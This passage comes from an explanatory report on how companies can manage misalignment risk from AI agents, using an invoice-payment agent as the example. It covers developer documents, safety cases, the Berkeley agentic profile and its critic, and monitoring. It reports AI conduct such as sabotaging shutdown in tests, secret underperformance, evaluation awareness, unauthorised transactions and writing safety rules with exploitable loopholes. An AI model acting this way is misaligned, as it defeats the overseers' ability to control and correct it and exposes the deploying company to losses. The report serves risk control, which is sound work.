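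- **Speed.** A clerk would struggle to make 100 improper payments before lunch.

In other respects an agent is easier to control than an employee. The company can run it through the same situation 1,000 times, record everything it does and remove its access without a disciplinary hearing. The company can also clear the agent's memory between tasks, which makes it harder for the agent to accumulate information but also removes useful facts, such as a supplier's change of bank account.

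### What the developer's documents can tell a deployer

Deployers can't examine how a model was trained, so they depend on three kinds of document for evidence about its tendencies. A system card describes the model's abilities and the results of the developer's tests, usually at release. A risk report weighs those results against the developer's safeguards and estimates how much danger remains. An outside evaluation gives an independent assessment of the model or of the developer's argument.

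| Document | What a deployer can learn | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the model compares with earlier ones in the developer's tests | Whether the results hold for its own prompts and tools |
| Risk report | Why the developer considers its safeguards sufficient | Evidence that the developer has removed from the public version |
| Outside evaluation | Where an independent reader found the evidence weak | Whether the evaluator saw everything that mattered |

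OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, includes results relevant to an invoice agent. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful steps such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

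These comparisons could help the company choose between the two models, but the overview gives no rates to put in a risk register. If Sol earned a serious flag in one task out of 500, a model with half that rate would earn one in 1,000. If a payment carries the same risk as a coding task, ten invoice agents running that model and together handling 18,400 unreviewed payments a month would misbehave about 18 times a month. If Sol's rate were instead one in 50,000, they would misbehave about twice a year.

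OpenAI is fairly open about the weak points in its evidence. The AI policy publication Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it." According to the trade site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs in 41.1% of samples that Astra recognised it was being tested when it used a lot of reasoning. Forkast also reports that misbehaviour is easier to detect from actions alone with Astra than with Sol. That favours controls based on payment records over those that depend on reading the agent's reasoning.

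Such judgements can change within weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

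A deployer shouldn't copy either rating into its own register. Anthropic's risk reports cover catastrophic risks from its systems as a whole, so an agent could split invoices every week without affecting the estimate. The reports also have a cut-off date. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events up to 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out. He adds that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

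Outside reviewers can find problems that a customer would miss. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that a central judgement about the same model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model.

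Public documents can mislead even a careful reader. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A customer who had read only the first version might have overestimated the monitoring.

Customers can't test some important claims, such as OpenAI's belief that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after the company's own incidents, describes new practices for outside partners that run cyber evaluations. These practices don't apply to customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards.

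The company should still ask its software maker which model the agent uses, which of the developer's safeguards are switched on, and how the finished agent behaved when an order was missing or an approver was slow. Asking takes little effort, and a refusal to answer is a reason to allow the agent less autonomy. Judging by the *2025 AI Agent Index*, the answers may lack detail.

### Writing a safety case

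A company can combine its own evidence with the developer's in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced models use them too, but it leaves out companies that build products on those models, so a deployer would have to write its own.

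The main claim for the invoice agents might be that they can't lose more than $500,000 in unapproved payments before staff stop them. It depends on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the payment service | A search for other bank credentials | A password in a clerk's email |
| The service enforces each cap | Live tests just above the limit | One payment that gets through |
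| The agents can't change the caps | A review of the service's administrator accounts | An agent that can log in as an administrator |
| Staff check every two working days and can stop all ten agents | Dated records and a shutdown drill | A missed check during a holiday |

None of these claims depends on the agents behaving well. If the company argued instead that the model wouldn't make improper payments, it would have to rely on the developer's tests and deal with the problems of evaluation awareness.

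A safety case makes it harder to overlook a missing step than a risk score does, because each claim needs its own evidence. It also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

The people who write the argument usually want approval, so they may collect evidence for each claim and stop looking for evidence against it. Somebody from outside the project should try to refute the argument, and the company should revise it whenever the agent or its access changes. That could take several weeks of skilled work, which is hard to justify for an agent that books meeting rooms but reasonable for ten agents that pay out $4.6 million a month.

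### The Berkeley profile and its critic

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (Madkour, Newman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, February 2026) is the most detailed attempt to add misalignment to an enterprise framework. It extends the four functions of NIST's framework to agents. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the profile at length.

The Berkeley researchers include deception and loss of control among the risks a company should identify. In one of their examples, an agent that helps draft its own safety rules recommends rules with loopholes it can use later. They want testers to study groups of agents as well as single ones, since an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others. They call for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions for agents at the two highest levels of autonomy, which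 would include the invoice agent.

When a company can't see an agent's reasoning clearly enough, they advise treating the agent as untrusted and containing it from outside. This assumes only that the agent may be capable of undermining its controls, not that it is malicious. They admit that methods for measuring deception and long-term harm are underdeveloped, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing other general-purpose AI.

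*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a post on Stanford Law School's website, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its controls take for granted what they are meant to ensure. The post makes three objections. Human checkpoints that start after a certain time or number of tool calls come too late, because the agent has already made the important decisions. A shutdown command works only if the agent obeys it, and the profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown in 79 out of 100 cases. Fixed permissions don't suit an agent that keeps changing its plans and passing work to other agents.

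The objection to late checkpoints is sound where payments are concerned. If a person stepped in only after 50 payments, the invoice agent could already have sent

50 × $4,900 = $245,000

But according to PPC Land, the Berkeley researchers recommend adding two safeguards to checkpoints of this kind: checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and putting fixed protections outside the model.

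The best reply to the second objection is that a shutdown doesn't need the agent's cooperation if it acts on something the agent can't control. For example, the company can set the payment service to refuse all the invoice agent's requests, so that the agent can't pay anyone even if it keeps running. This also addresses the post's warning that stopping one agent doesn't stop others it has passed work to, provided they all have to use the same service. If another agent holds a separate bank credential, the company has to revoke that too.

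Fixed limits also don't have to change when an agent's plans do. A $25,000 cap holds whether the agent works alone or creates 50 helpers, as long as their payments count towards the same total. The post's author recommends his own catalogue of 48 controls, including spending limits and a dry run before each action. Many are sensible, but they have the same weakness as the controls he criticises, since a spending limit is useless if the agent can edit it.

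The critic's argument is harder to answer when no outside system can recognise the harm, as with the recruitment agent's rankings. Checking the agent's plan before it acts may not help, because the plan could describe the ranking in acceptable terms. For such work, the company has to compare samples of the results with independent human judgements or leave the decision to people.

### Who has reported using these additions

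The clearest reports come from AI developers monitoring their own agents. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags actions that depart from what users wanted. OpenAI has since added misalignment monitoring wherever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

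OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account of how a company changed its controls. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. An ordinary company could copy the pause and the new tests, but it couldn't retrain the model as OpenAI did.

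Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest published equivalent to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

No ordinary deployer appears to have reported rating agents by the worst loss they could cause, limiting its exposure to any one model, or writing a safety case for an agent. Terminal 3's payroll agent comes closest, because a credential limits how much each monthly run can transfer. Other companies may have similar limits they don't publish, particularly banks, which already have staff and software for tracking exposure to a single counterparty.
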